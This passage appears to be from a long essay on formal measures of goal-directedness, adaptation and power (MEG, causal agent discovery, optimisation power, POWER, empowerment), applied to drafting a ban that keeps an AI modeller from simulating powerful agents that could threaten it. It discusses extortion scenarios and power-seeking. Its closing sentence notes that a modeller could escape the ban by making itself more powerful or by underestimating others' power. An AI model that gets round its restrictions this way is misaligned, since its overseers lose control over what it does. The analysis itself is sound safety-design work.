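In the mouse example, the tester already suspects that the mouse wants the cheese. A drafter who wants to cover distant aliens, or even a new trading company, may not know their goals. MacDermott and colleagues handle this by searching over a class of utility functions and reporting the highest MEG that any of them achieves. The tester names target variables, meaning the outcomes the entity might care about, and the search covers every goal that can be stated in terms of them. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three goals: wanting the cheese,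 wanting not to have it, and not caring.

For larger problems, the search represents the utility function with a neural network and adjusts it step by step to improve the predictions. The search can get stuck on a goal that predicts behaviour well but is not the best predictor, so the result is a lower bound on the true score. An entity that scores low may still have a goal that the search failed to find.

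The tester doesn't always have to identify the entity's ultimate aim. If an entity can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate one, its MEG for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as for the distant one. As MacDermott and colleagues put it, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. If an alien could influence the far future only through the computers it controls, for example, a test on those computers would detect it. The result isn't guaranteed if the entity has even one way to affect the distant outcome that bypasses the intermediate one.

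The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 squares by 10. The entity starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, while a wind sometimes blows it up towards a cliff that runs along the top row. It gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, researchers added random moves to optimal policies. With no random moves, a policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. The score fell to 2.4 when a tenth of the moves were random and to 0.20 when half were. The unknown-goal scores fell less steeply, to 26.1 and 2.9. The steep drop for the known goal probably comes from the way MEG models serious mistakes as rarer than minor ones. That fits the average chess player better than assuming all mistakes are equally likely, but these policies were as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. This is a problem for a ban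 because an entity could greatly lower its known-goal score with a few careless moves. The unknown-goal version seems harder to manipulate.

The other experiment made the goal easier by widening it from one square to four. As the goal grew, the score for an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9 at the widest. The overall decline makes sense because when many policies reach a goal, reaching it is weak evidence of trying to. The unknown-goal score stayed between 32 and 36 throughout, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares. With a single goal square, the unknown-goal search returned 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true goal, because the search gives only a lower bound.

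These experiments all ran on one laptop, in a world of 40 squares. MacDermott and colleagues call them preliminary and warn that the calculation may be intractable in large settings. They leave open how serious this problem is for real systems.

### What the score leaves out

The choice of target variables can decide the result. If the tester counts an entity's own actions among the outcomes it might care about, every entity that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score, since one can always say it wanted to do what it did. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would look perfectly goal-directed about its own text. If the tester leaves out the variable the entity cares about, the score may be close to zero. A ban meant to guard against threats could narrow the choice by listing outcomes an extortionist would plausibly want to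 change, such as money, territory, computing hardware and the contents of the modeller's output.

MEG also gives the same score for avoiding a goal as for pursuing it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a tester can make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. The unsigned score seems better for a ban, because a saboteur who reliably ruins what others value is at least as dangerous to model as somebody who wants it for himself. The unsigned score also happens to detect the mouse that goes the wrong way every time because of a false belief.

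Two goals can be impossible to tell apart until the situation changes. Suppose the cheese has always been in a yellow dish. "Get the cheese" and "reach the yellow dish" then predict the mouse equally well, and their predictions differ only when somebody moves the cheese to a blue dish. Scores can also differ completely between two policies that differ only in their first move, because that move may lead to different parts of the world from then on. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that watching how a system responds to deliberate changes might separate its true goals from goals that merely fit its past behaviour. The draft rule's adaptation test is based on this idea.

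The hardest requirement to meet is access to the entity's environment. A tester can estimate how an entity behaves from its recorded choices, but to know what a given level of success would look like, the tester also has to run other policies in the same environment. For a steelmaker, that means finding out what would happen to a firm that set its prices at random. Nobody can rerun the steel market, so any score for a company will depend on a model of the market.

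An exact score also requires the entity's policy, so a modeller under a ban would again have to leave the test to somebody else or work from cruder information. For a steelmaker, the cruder information could be a record of whether the firm raised or lowered its price in each of the last fifty quarters. No such record exists for hostile aliens, so the modeller would have to score an alien it had made up. It would learn nothing from the score, because any alien worth worrying about is assumed to have goals. The drafter may as well write "has goals" into the description of the excluded aliens and use the measure only for entities on Earth.

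### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They base their case against MEG and similar measures on variations of the mouse story, some of which are much stronger objections than others.

In one variation, the maze contains no cheese. Every strategy then does equally well, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from the best possible search, and the paper concludes that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. The zero-influence result contradicts this, since the mouse scores 0. The paper responds in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it doesn't affect a rule with a cut-off above zero, because all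 of them fall below it. The example does show that the measure can miss a goal the entity currently has no way to pursue. A mouse that would cross any maze for cheese scores 0 in a maze without any, as an ambitious general might in solitary confinement. A tester should therefore run the measure where the goal is within reach.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone that can't move, and accept that the zero-influence result may already cover it. Their next example is meant to escape that result. They replace the cheese with a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. They say that whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how one sets up the model. They have a point about the wording, because the result as stated applies when no causal path leads from the mouse's choice to the goal, and one could draw a path here. But MEG is 0 with or without that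 path. If both turns lead to the same utility, every policy has the same average utility, so the only prediction in the set is an even guess. MEG could rise above 0 only if the tester chose a different goal that distinguishes the two routes, such as entering the hole from the left.

The argument from granularity is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. In the corridor, all these goals predict the same moves and score 0.69. The zero-influence result doesn't rule any of them out, because the mouse can affect every one. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn what the mouse really wants, but applying a ban requires only showing that some goal on its list predicts the entity well. A tie between two listed goals doesn't change the verdict. For threats,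 not knowing the exact goal is even welcome, since the ban exists to stop the modeller from working out precise demands.

How finely the rule describes outcomes can still change the verdict when the candidate goals differ in difficulty. In CliffWorld, the same policy scored 18.9 for reaching any of four squares and 35.4 for the best-fitting goal that the search found, so a cut-off of 25 would give different verdicts for the two goals. The rule therefore has to list its outcomes and state how finely it describes them.

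The last example has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each choice depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the mathematics behind MEG doesn't allow. Game theory can break such loops, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the tester has to assume a lot about what each mouse knows.

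A tester could avoid the loop by holding one mouse's habits fixed and scoring the other against them. The zero-influence result would then apply as usual, but only while those habits lasted. This may be good enough for two firms that adjust their prices slowly, but it is poorly suited to the danger that motivates the ban, an entity that chooses its policy by anticipating the modeller. This objection is the most serious one for a modelling ban, and MEG does not yet resolve it.

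### A relative measure in a fixed rule

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) supports the broader claim behind these examples. It argues that any measurement of agency depends on four prior choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causes to consider, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For the third choice, it cites an old result that behaviour alone can never single out a goal, because a goal that assigns zero to everything is consistent with whatever a system does. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. The paper describes its case as purely philosophical and offers no formal proof, but MEG illustrates it well because its scores depend so much on the chosen variables.

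Some researchers see this dependence on a frame as a reason to look for another test. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The paper proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and it reserves genuine agency for the highest. Even if that classification is correct, it supplies only a necessary condition, so it could rule out a stone or a simple thermostat, but an entity in the top class would still need further tests.

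A rule can work without an objective measure if it fixes the frame of reference in advance. Traffic law measures a car's speed relative to the road, even though a car parked at the equator is moving at well over 1,000 kilometres an hour around the Earth's axis. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends MEG in much the same way, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. It shows that maximising some goal would produce roughly the observed behaviour, but leaves open whether that goal is really the entity's own.

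For a ban against threats, it is enough that a goal predicts how an entity would respond to the modeller, because that makes the threat clear whether or not the entity "really" has the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and use the measures only in appropriate settings. They prefer to watch many agents interact in a realistic simulation, which human evaluators could do but a modeller under the ban couldn't.

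With the frame fixed, the draft rule's first condition might require that some goal, stated in terms of the listed outcomes and at the stated level of detail, achieve at least a quarter of the maximum possible MEG and a total of at least 5 nats over the recorded choices. Both thresholds are illustrative. The 80 per cent mouse, which achieves 28 per cent of the maximum, would meet the condition after 26 choices. A strong chess program probably would within a game or two if winning were on the list. A thermostat could meet it within minutes if the list included room temperature, so this condition can't identify a powerful agent by itself.

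## Testing whether the entity would adapt if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The paper uses the example of a rock in a pipe to show why observed behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, so someone who knows only what the rock does might credit it with the goal of stopping the water. But the rock would stay the same size if someone fitted a wider pipe, so it doesn't meet the definition.

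The draft rule takes its second condition from this definition. The rock example is an objection to the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares descriptions of recorded behaviour. Kenton and colleagues add that this method reveals little about an entity that makes a single choice between two options, because describing the choice by a goal is no shorter than stating the choice directly. Such a simple entity may still adapt if its actions have different effects.

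### The mouse on the ice

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse can't see it. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

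pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants the cheese should go right.

Now suppose the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, making p = 0.25. Choosing right then succeeds with probability 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30, and choosing left with probability 0.70. If the mouse learns about the ice and starts choosing left, it passes the test. A smaller change, such as to p = 0.6, would not test this, because choosing right would still succeed 58 per cent of the time, and a mouse that understood the ice would behave just like one that ignored it. The tester has to find a change that makes a different policy best.

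The mouse also needs a chance to learn about the change. To capture this, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. Object-level variables represent what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that describes how it comes about. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, and the other two mechanisms are p and q.

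Moving the cheese by hand after the mouse has set off is an object-level intervention, and the mouse can't adapt to it. If the tester instead changes the ice for every future run, which is a mechanism intervention, the mouse can learn the new odds. Once it has finished learning, the tester can infer its new policy from many runs.

### From experiments to a diagram

The discovery procedure turns the results of such experiments into a diagram of who is deciding what, and for the sake of what:

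1. Hold every variable fixed except two. Change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second, and repeat for every pair. In the mouse's case, arrows run from the ice and from the cheese's location to the policy.
2. For each arrow into a policy, cut the variable behind it off from everything it affects. If the policy still responds, the entity values that variable for its own sake. The cheese passes this check. The mouse's position fails, because a mouse whose position has no effect on getting cheese has no reason to care about the ice.
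3. Cut the entity's choice off from everything it affects. If the policy stops responding, it was responding for the sake of the consequences. A mouse whose choice no longer moves it has no reason to keep track of the cheese.
4. Wherever an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a utility and the one at its end a decision. Decisions and utilities that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

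For the mouse, the procedure identifies one decision (which way to go) and one utility (the cheese), with the mouse's position only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that no agent switch between equally good policies without a reason and that every agent always choose its best available policy, which an average chess player fails to do in every game.

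The procedure can also require many comparisons. The mouse's diagram has six variables, and if each has two settings, the first step may need 480 comparisons. With ten object-level variables and their ten mechanisms, the number rises to about 100 million. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist, but they usually require further assumptions.

### The thermostat and the frozen policy

The thermostat that turns a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21 meets the first condition but fails the adaptation test. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches the device on and leaves it running as the room gets colder, because its policy hasn't changed. But if its designers had known about the cooling device, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone isn't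 an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

They reach the same conclusion about many AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a training process adjusts a system's policy by rewarding good results. Developers then often freeze the policy, so it stops learning. If its actions start to have different effects, the frozen policy will generally carry on as before unless developers retrain it. The training process therefore passes the test, but the policy it produced generally fails.

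The word "generally" covers some awkward cases. A policy that learned to go left because the cheese was always on the left will still go left if someone moves the cheese. A second policy, which can see the squares and learned to go wherever the cheese is, will follow it without any retraining. One tester may say that the second policy hasn't adapted, because its rule, "go to the cheese", hasn't changed. Another may treat the rule as part of the policy's mechanism and say that its behaviour has adapted.

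Language models make the problem harder because they can adapt while their internal parameters stay fixed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same causal definition but grades adaptation. It rates a thermostat's adaptation as "none", a language model's as "contextual", because the model adjusts to what it reads in a conversation, and a human's as "reflective", because people can abandon a whole strategy. A model that reads that the floor is now slippery may change its plan, so freezing a system's parameters doesn't guarantee that it will fail the test.

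### Whether an entity includes its maker

Whether a thermostat and its designer form one object depends partly on what counts as an object. Someone who thinks of objects as extended in time can count the finished thermostat and its whole history, including its design, as one object. Most people think of an agent as something that exists at a given moment, and would call the designer the agent and the thermostat her product.

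When zac_kenton (2022) summarised the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, the researcher Ryan Carey asked in a comment whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", meaning agents in their own right.

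A ban meant to guard against threats would have a dangerous gap if the adaptation test left out an entity's makers. Suppose a rival company builds an AI with a fixed rule to wipe the modeller's backups if the modeller publishes a security flaw. The AI fails the test because it would follow the rule even if the modeller no longer cared about the backups. Yet the threat is especially credible because nobody can persuade the AI to drop the rule, and the company chose that rule for its effect on the modeller.

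Counting every entity together with its makers would make the test too broad. Thermostats, door locks and reflexes would all pass, and the test would exclude little except rocks and weather. As a compromise, a drafter could count an entity together with only those who could revise it within, say, a year. The AI and the company would then pass together, because the company could still withdraw or change its threat. A probe that left Earth decades ago and accepts no new instructions would fail, as would anything else that has outlived its makers. The rule would need a separate clause for standing threats of that kind, because the fixed policy itself is the danger.

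### What the tester has to supply

Carey's main objection was that the definition works on diagrams already divided into object-level and mechanism variables, but physical systems don't come divided that way. Everitt answered that repetition supplies the division. Whatever happens within a round is object-level, and whatever carries over between rounds is a mechanism. For example, if a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines, its rule for choosing in round two depends on what it won in round one. This division works for a firm that sets prices every quarter, but not for an entity that makes one enormous choice. It is also doubtful for people, who can change their policy mid-round because of a single event.

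The tester must also be able to change the effects of the entity's actions. This is easy in a software simulation, but nobody can make steel behave differently to see how a steelmaker reacts. For threats to the modeller, though, the most important effect is how the modeller responds, and its operators control that. Suppose a steelmaker offers the modeller discounts in return for favourable forecasts. The operators could have the modeller ignore the discounts for a year. If the offers stop, the steelmaker was probably making them to influence the modeller. A clever steelmaker that suspected a test might keep making offers, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

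According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of the paper's authors, Jon Richens and Everitt later found that a system must have a causal model to generalise robustly when its circumstances change. A tester who can inspect a program might therefore look for such a model instead of changing the program's surroundings. Finding one would show that the program has something it needs to adapt well, but not that it would adapt.

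The procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. In its pure form, it draws an arrow for any difference in the policy, however small, so a tester with noisy data needs a cut-off. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, propose measuring how fast and how well an entity adapts, to how many kinds of change, and to how many different goals. How well it adapts can be measured by regret, the shortfall from the best possible result. After the ice gets worse, a mouse that keeps choosing right gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time, when the best possible is 70 per cent, so its regret is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A mouse that chooses left 80 per cent of the time gets the cheese 62 per cent of the time, so its regret is 0.08.

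Dennett distinguishes between entities that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. An entity that adapts only by evolution or experience would need many encounters with the modeller before it learned to threaten the modeller, while one that plans could do so at the first encounter.

### A threat that the procedure misses

Kenton and colleagues describe a case that looks a lot like extortion and that their own procedure gets wrong. Red's choice affects Blue's utility but not Red's own, which depends on what Blue chooses. Red may still be able to do well by adopting a policy that gives Blue a reason to choose what Red wants. But the procedure labels Red's choice as chance, as it would the weather, because there is no path from that choice to Red's own utility.

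An extortionist who gains from carrying out a threat only through the victim's response is in Red's position. The procedure would still detect most extortionists on Earth, because they also earn money and avoid prison by ordinary means. It might not detect an alien that can affect Earth only through the modeller's expectations about it. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend the procedure to agents that use their policies in this way. Until someone works that out, a ban against threats needs to count influence through the modeller's policy as a separate path.

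The procedure also mistakenly merges two agents that share a goal. For example, it treats a robot assistant and the person it helps as one agent if they have the same utility. This mistake matters less for a ban, because the merged agent still passes the test.

### Entities nobody can experiment on

Kenton and colleagues say that their experiments can also serve as thought experiments. A thought experiment is the only way to test a distant alien, but, as with MEG, the result would only reflect what the modeller had put into its own description of the alien.

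The modeller, or someone inspecting it, can still test the hypothesis by checking whether it contains an arrow from the modeller's policy to the alien's, meaning that the alien would act differently if the modeller responded differently. The story of the box depends on that arrow, because the aliens punish the AI only if they expect punishment to work. A hypothesis in which aliens exist and build things, but don't take the modeller into account, doesn't contain it. Checking for the arrow also avoids having to work out what the alien would demand.

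This check is easy only if the hypothesis is a diagram with labelled parts, and a neural network has no such labels. The modeller could also store a table of how the alien would reply to each of the modeller's possible actions. The table would contain no arrow between policies, but it would carry the same threat as the frozen AI with its rule about backups, so the check would also have to cover replies to individual actions.

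### Which choices the rule must fix

The result of an adaptation test depends on which variables the tester includes. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or incorrect. If the tester includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the tester omits the blueprint, or the goal if the tester omits the readings instead.

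Abel and colleagues use this result to argue that agency is frame-dependent. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly argues that when an approach models agents from outside, as it says the causal definition does, the verdict may vary with how much agency the observer assumes. A drafter can't remove this dependence, but can write down the four choices on which Abel and colleagues say a verdict depends.

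The test requires first deciding what counts as part of the entity. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, someone testing an AI system has to decide whether to include the developers who can retrain it, and the one-year limit is a possible way to decide.

The drafter must also list the causal variables, because these determine whether the entity counts as the source of its own actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall, but a diagram that omits the ball wouldn't show this. In a ban meant to protect against threats, the list should include the modeller's own policy. Third, the drafter must choose which goals count as meaningful, and can use the list of outcomes from the first condition to decide.

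Finally, the drafter has to define adaptation. Abel and colleagues quote a 1963 remark by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Even the thermostat is adaptive with respect to temperature. The rule could say that an entity adapts if, after a change in how the modeller responds to it, its policy recovers at least half of what the best new policy would. By the same measure, the mouse that chooses left 80 per cent of the time after the ice gets worse passes, because it recovers 0.32 of a possible 0.40, or 80 per cent. The one-half threshold is as arbitrary as the thresholds for MEG, but different testers could apply it and get the same answer.

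### A hierarchy meant to avoid frames

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* tries to avoid the observer's choices by looking at how a system transforms its inputs. A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input, apart from some noise. A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule T, which may involve a memory. In a Class III system the rule itself changes after each response R:

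T(next) = G(T, R).

Only Class III meets the paper's necessary condition for agency.

The evidence comes from computer simulations of three devices: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received), and an adaptive memristor with extra feedback that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity. The switch responded instantly to a repeating signal. The ordinary memristor's response depended on its recent history but traced the same loop in every cycle. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted, and its responses fell increasingly out of step with the signal, sometimes early and sometimes late. The measurements clearly separate three devices whose equations place them in different classes. They don't show that the classes correspond to differences in agency among animals, firms or trained AI systems, and nothing in the adaptive memristor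 resembles a wish to influence anyone.

The simulated thermostat is also odd because it switches between two settings on a timer, regardless of its input. The paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. The thermostat with limits of 19 and 21 degrees would belong in Class II, because whether it heats a room at 20 degrees depends on whether it was already heating.

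More seriously, the line between Class II and Class III depends on what the observer counts as memory. The adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity according to fixed equations. If the observer counts that sensitivity as part of the device's memory, the whole device follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Any system in which G is fixed can be reclassified in the same way, so the hierarchy still depends on a frame.

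A drafter could quickly exempt simple devices by exempting everything below Class III. But that might also exempt the frozen AI that threatens the backups, since it may follow a fixed rule with no memory of its own responses. The ban would then let the modeller work out the threat in full.

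## Setting the threshold for "powerful"

A mouse that always runs to the cheese gets the highest possible score on MEG, the measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour. If the mouse learns to turn the other way when the ice gets worse, it also passes the adaptation test. A ban that covered such mice would cover most animals and much software, so the draft rule also needs a minimum level of power. Researchers have proposed several formulas for power, but they disagree about whether power depends on what an entity can work out or on what it owns.

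### Optimisation power in bits

In two essays from 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target an entity hits:

OP = log₂(N / n).

N is the number of possible outcomes, and n is the number that the entity ranks at least as high as the one that happened. Suppose a steelmaker's year can end in 1,024 ways and the steelmaker gets the one it likes best. Then N is 1,024 and n is 1, so its optimisation power is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Each further bit halves n/N, so 20 bits corresponds to about one outcome in a million.

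The figure changes if someone changes the set of outcomes, even when the steelmaker does exactly the same thing. Suppose a second tester adds 1,024 kinds of bankruptcy that the first tester left out. The steelmaker has now achieved the best of 2,048 outcomes and scores 11 bits. If a third tester instead merges the original outcomes in pairs, the steelmaker scores 9 bits.

Changing the baseline can matter more. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, replaces the count with a default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if the entity doesn't act or takes some default action. The score is then −log₂ of the default probability of doing at least this well. If steel is booming and the steelmaker's usual routine would have given it a one-in-eight chance of the best outcome, its score falls from 10 bits to 3. A commenter on the post claims that finding the right default is "the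 entire problem". A measure that reflects how much easier it is to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert needs someone's estimate of how likely tacos are in each place.

Even with an agreed baseline, a harmless program can get a high score. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a program that must print ten million identical bits. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so a few lines of code score 9,999,999 bits. Printing a pleasant song as an MP3 file is much harder but scores lower, because many more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that somebody who could only try strings at random would find the identical bits harder. This justifies the formula, but a trivial program could still exceed a drafter's threshold.

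The opposite error, scoring a powerful agent as weak, is worse for a ban. Another commenter describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't come up heads on its next flip. It can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star) to power its search for evidence that the coin survived. A drafter could correct for this by asking how well the entity could achieve any outcome on the rule's list, instead of how well it achieved its own goal. The rule also has to set a time period, because a machine that solves an eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits for one solution and 6 for two.

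The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth also lets people reach unlikely goals, so the measure doesn't isolate intelligence. In one commenter's example, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account immediately has more optimisation power than Einstein. Yudkowsky's remedy is to divide optimisation power by the resources used, so he calls evolution stupid by human standards even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly. But a ban against threats should probably use optimisation power without dividing it, because money can back a threat just as cunning can. Dividing would also require a list of resources, and a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* points out that what counts as a resource depends on the entity's ultimate goal.

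### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) measures skill across every environment that a computer could simulate. For a policy π,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over the environments μ. V is the average total reward that the policy earns in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K), so simple environments count for more. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 1 bit and 10 bits. A policy that earned the full reward in the complicated environment and nothing in the simple one would score 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A policy that earned 30 per cent of the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complicated one would score 0.15. A chess program resembles the first policy, so it scores close to zero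 however well it plays.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* prefers Legg's AIQ test, which estimates the sum by running a system in a random sample of environments. That works for programs, and a company could in principle put its staff through the same environments, but the result would leave out the steelworks, because each environment supplies its own resources.

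The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weights look especially unsuitable for a ban. An economy with banks, courts and data centres takes a very long program to describe and so gets very little weight, which means that skill at extortion in such an economy would add almost nothing to the score.

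### POWER

Turner and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They measure how good a position is for pursuing goals in general, and write the result in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

Here, s is the current situation, and R is a reward function drawn at random from a chosen distribution. V*(s) is the highest total reward anyone could earn from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the entity can no longer change the reward for its current situation.

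Suppose an entity must move to one of k places and stay there for good, and the reward in each place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its POWER is the average value of the highest of the k rewards, which is k / (k + 1). That is 0.5 for one place, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. This is a simple case of the paper's result that an entity has more POWER in states with more options.

The formula assumes perfect choices, so it does not measure skill. Einstein and the village idiot would have the same POWER if they had the same bank password. An appendix defines suboptimal POWER, which replaces the best possible policy with the one the entity would follow for each goal. An entity that chose among the nine places at random would then score ½ instead of 0.9. The gap of 0.4 comes from its lack of skill, so comparing the two versions separates skill from resources better than Yudkowsky's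 division does.

Calculating POWER requires a model of the possible situations and how each action leads from one to another. Programmers can write such a model for a grid but not for the steel industry. A threshold would also be awkward to set because entities with very different reach can score almost the same near the top of the scale. In the example, a thousand places give a POWER of about 0.999 and a million give about 0.999999.

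### Empowerment

Another measure treats the world as a communication channel. An entity sends actions into it, and *Empowerment* (2013) asks how much information about those actions could arrive in what the entity later senses:

𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

A is the action, S′ is the later sensor state, and I is the number of bits that S′ reveals about A. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions. If eight actions reliably lead to eight different states, empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If they all lead to the same state, it is 0.

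The mouse on the ice shows the effect of chance. On a dry floor, its choice between left and right gives it 1 bit. On ice, if it reaches the square it chose only 75 per cent of the time, it has 0.19 bits, and at 50 per cent it has none. If it slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, it has 0.19 bits again, because a mouse that knew about the ice could choose the side opposite the one it wanted to reach.

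Measuring empowerment requires no assumption about an entity's goals, which is useful when nobody knows what it wants. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that empowerment depends on the entity's potential actions, not on what it does. An entity too foolish to use its options therefore scores as high as one that would use the same options well.

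In the standard definition of empowerment, influence counts only if the entity can sense the result. If a company ruined somebody without ever finding out, that would not count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets the researcher choose which parts of the future state the sensor covers, so a drafter could have it cover the outcomes listed in the rule. But the number of bits doesn't measure how important those outcomes are. A shop owner whose sign has 1,000 lamps that she can switch separately has 1,000 bits, while an officer who can either launch a missile or not has 1 bit. The list would therefore have to be short and exclude trivial outcomes such as which lamps are lit.

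*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accounts for resources by excluding action sequences that an entity's starting budget can't cover. If a company can afford only four of its eight options, its empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version of empowerment, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a firm that watches its rivals, this is a better fit than a version in which the firm must fix a year of moves in advance.

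All this takes a lot of computation. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls empowerment "notoriously expensive to compute". *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) found the standard algorithm too slow for a robot to use while moving, and proposed a faster one.

| Measure | Can anyone compute it? | Skill or resources? | Can it compare a company with a program? |
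|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | Exactly in small, formal problems; otherwise by estimate | Mixes them | Yes, with the same outcomes and the same default |
| Universal intelligence | No, but sampling gives an estimate for programs | Skill | Only by ignoring the company's assets |
| POWER | In small models | Resources; the suboptimal version adds skill | Only if one model of the world contains both |
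| Empowerment | In small models, with approximations for robots | Reach; a budget limit brings in resources | Yes, with the same listed outcomes |

Optimisation power, with two changes, is probably the most suitable measure for threats. The tester would ask what the entity could achieve for any listed goal, and would use a default written into the rule. The measure would then cover a variety of goals, as POWER does, and keep a scale in bits, on which large differences remain visible. Unlike empowerment, it would also depend on the entity's real skill.

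### A fixed threshold or one relative to the modeller

A drafter could set the threshold at a fixed number, say 20 bits, or relative to the modeller. A relative rule might cover any entity that can hit a target at most 1,024 times as large as the smallest the modeller can hit, a difference of 10 bits.

There is a good argument for the relative version. A very capable modeller has little to fear from a corner shop, and whether a simulated mind could take over the system running it depends on which of them is stronger. But under this version, the ban covers fewer agents as the modeller improves. When the modeller has 30 bits, its ban covers a steelmaker with 24. After an upgrade to 36 bits, the ban begins at 26, and the modeller may model the steelmaker in full.

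Upgrading the modeller doesn't make the steelmaker any safer to model. The steelmaker can still harm the modeller's operators, whom the upgrade may not protect. The upgraded modeller can also predict the steelmaker more precisely, so it can more easily work out a threat that nobody has sent. And a modeller that finds the ban a hindrance could escape it by becoming more powerful, or by underestimating everyone else's power.

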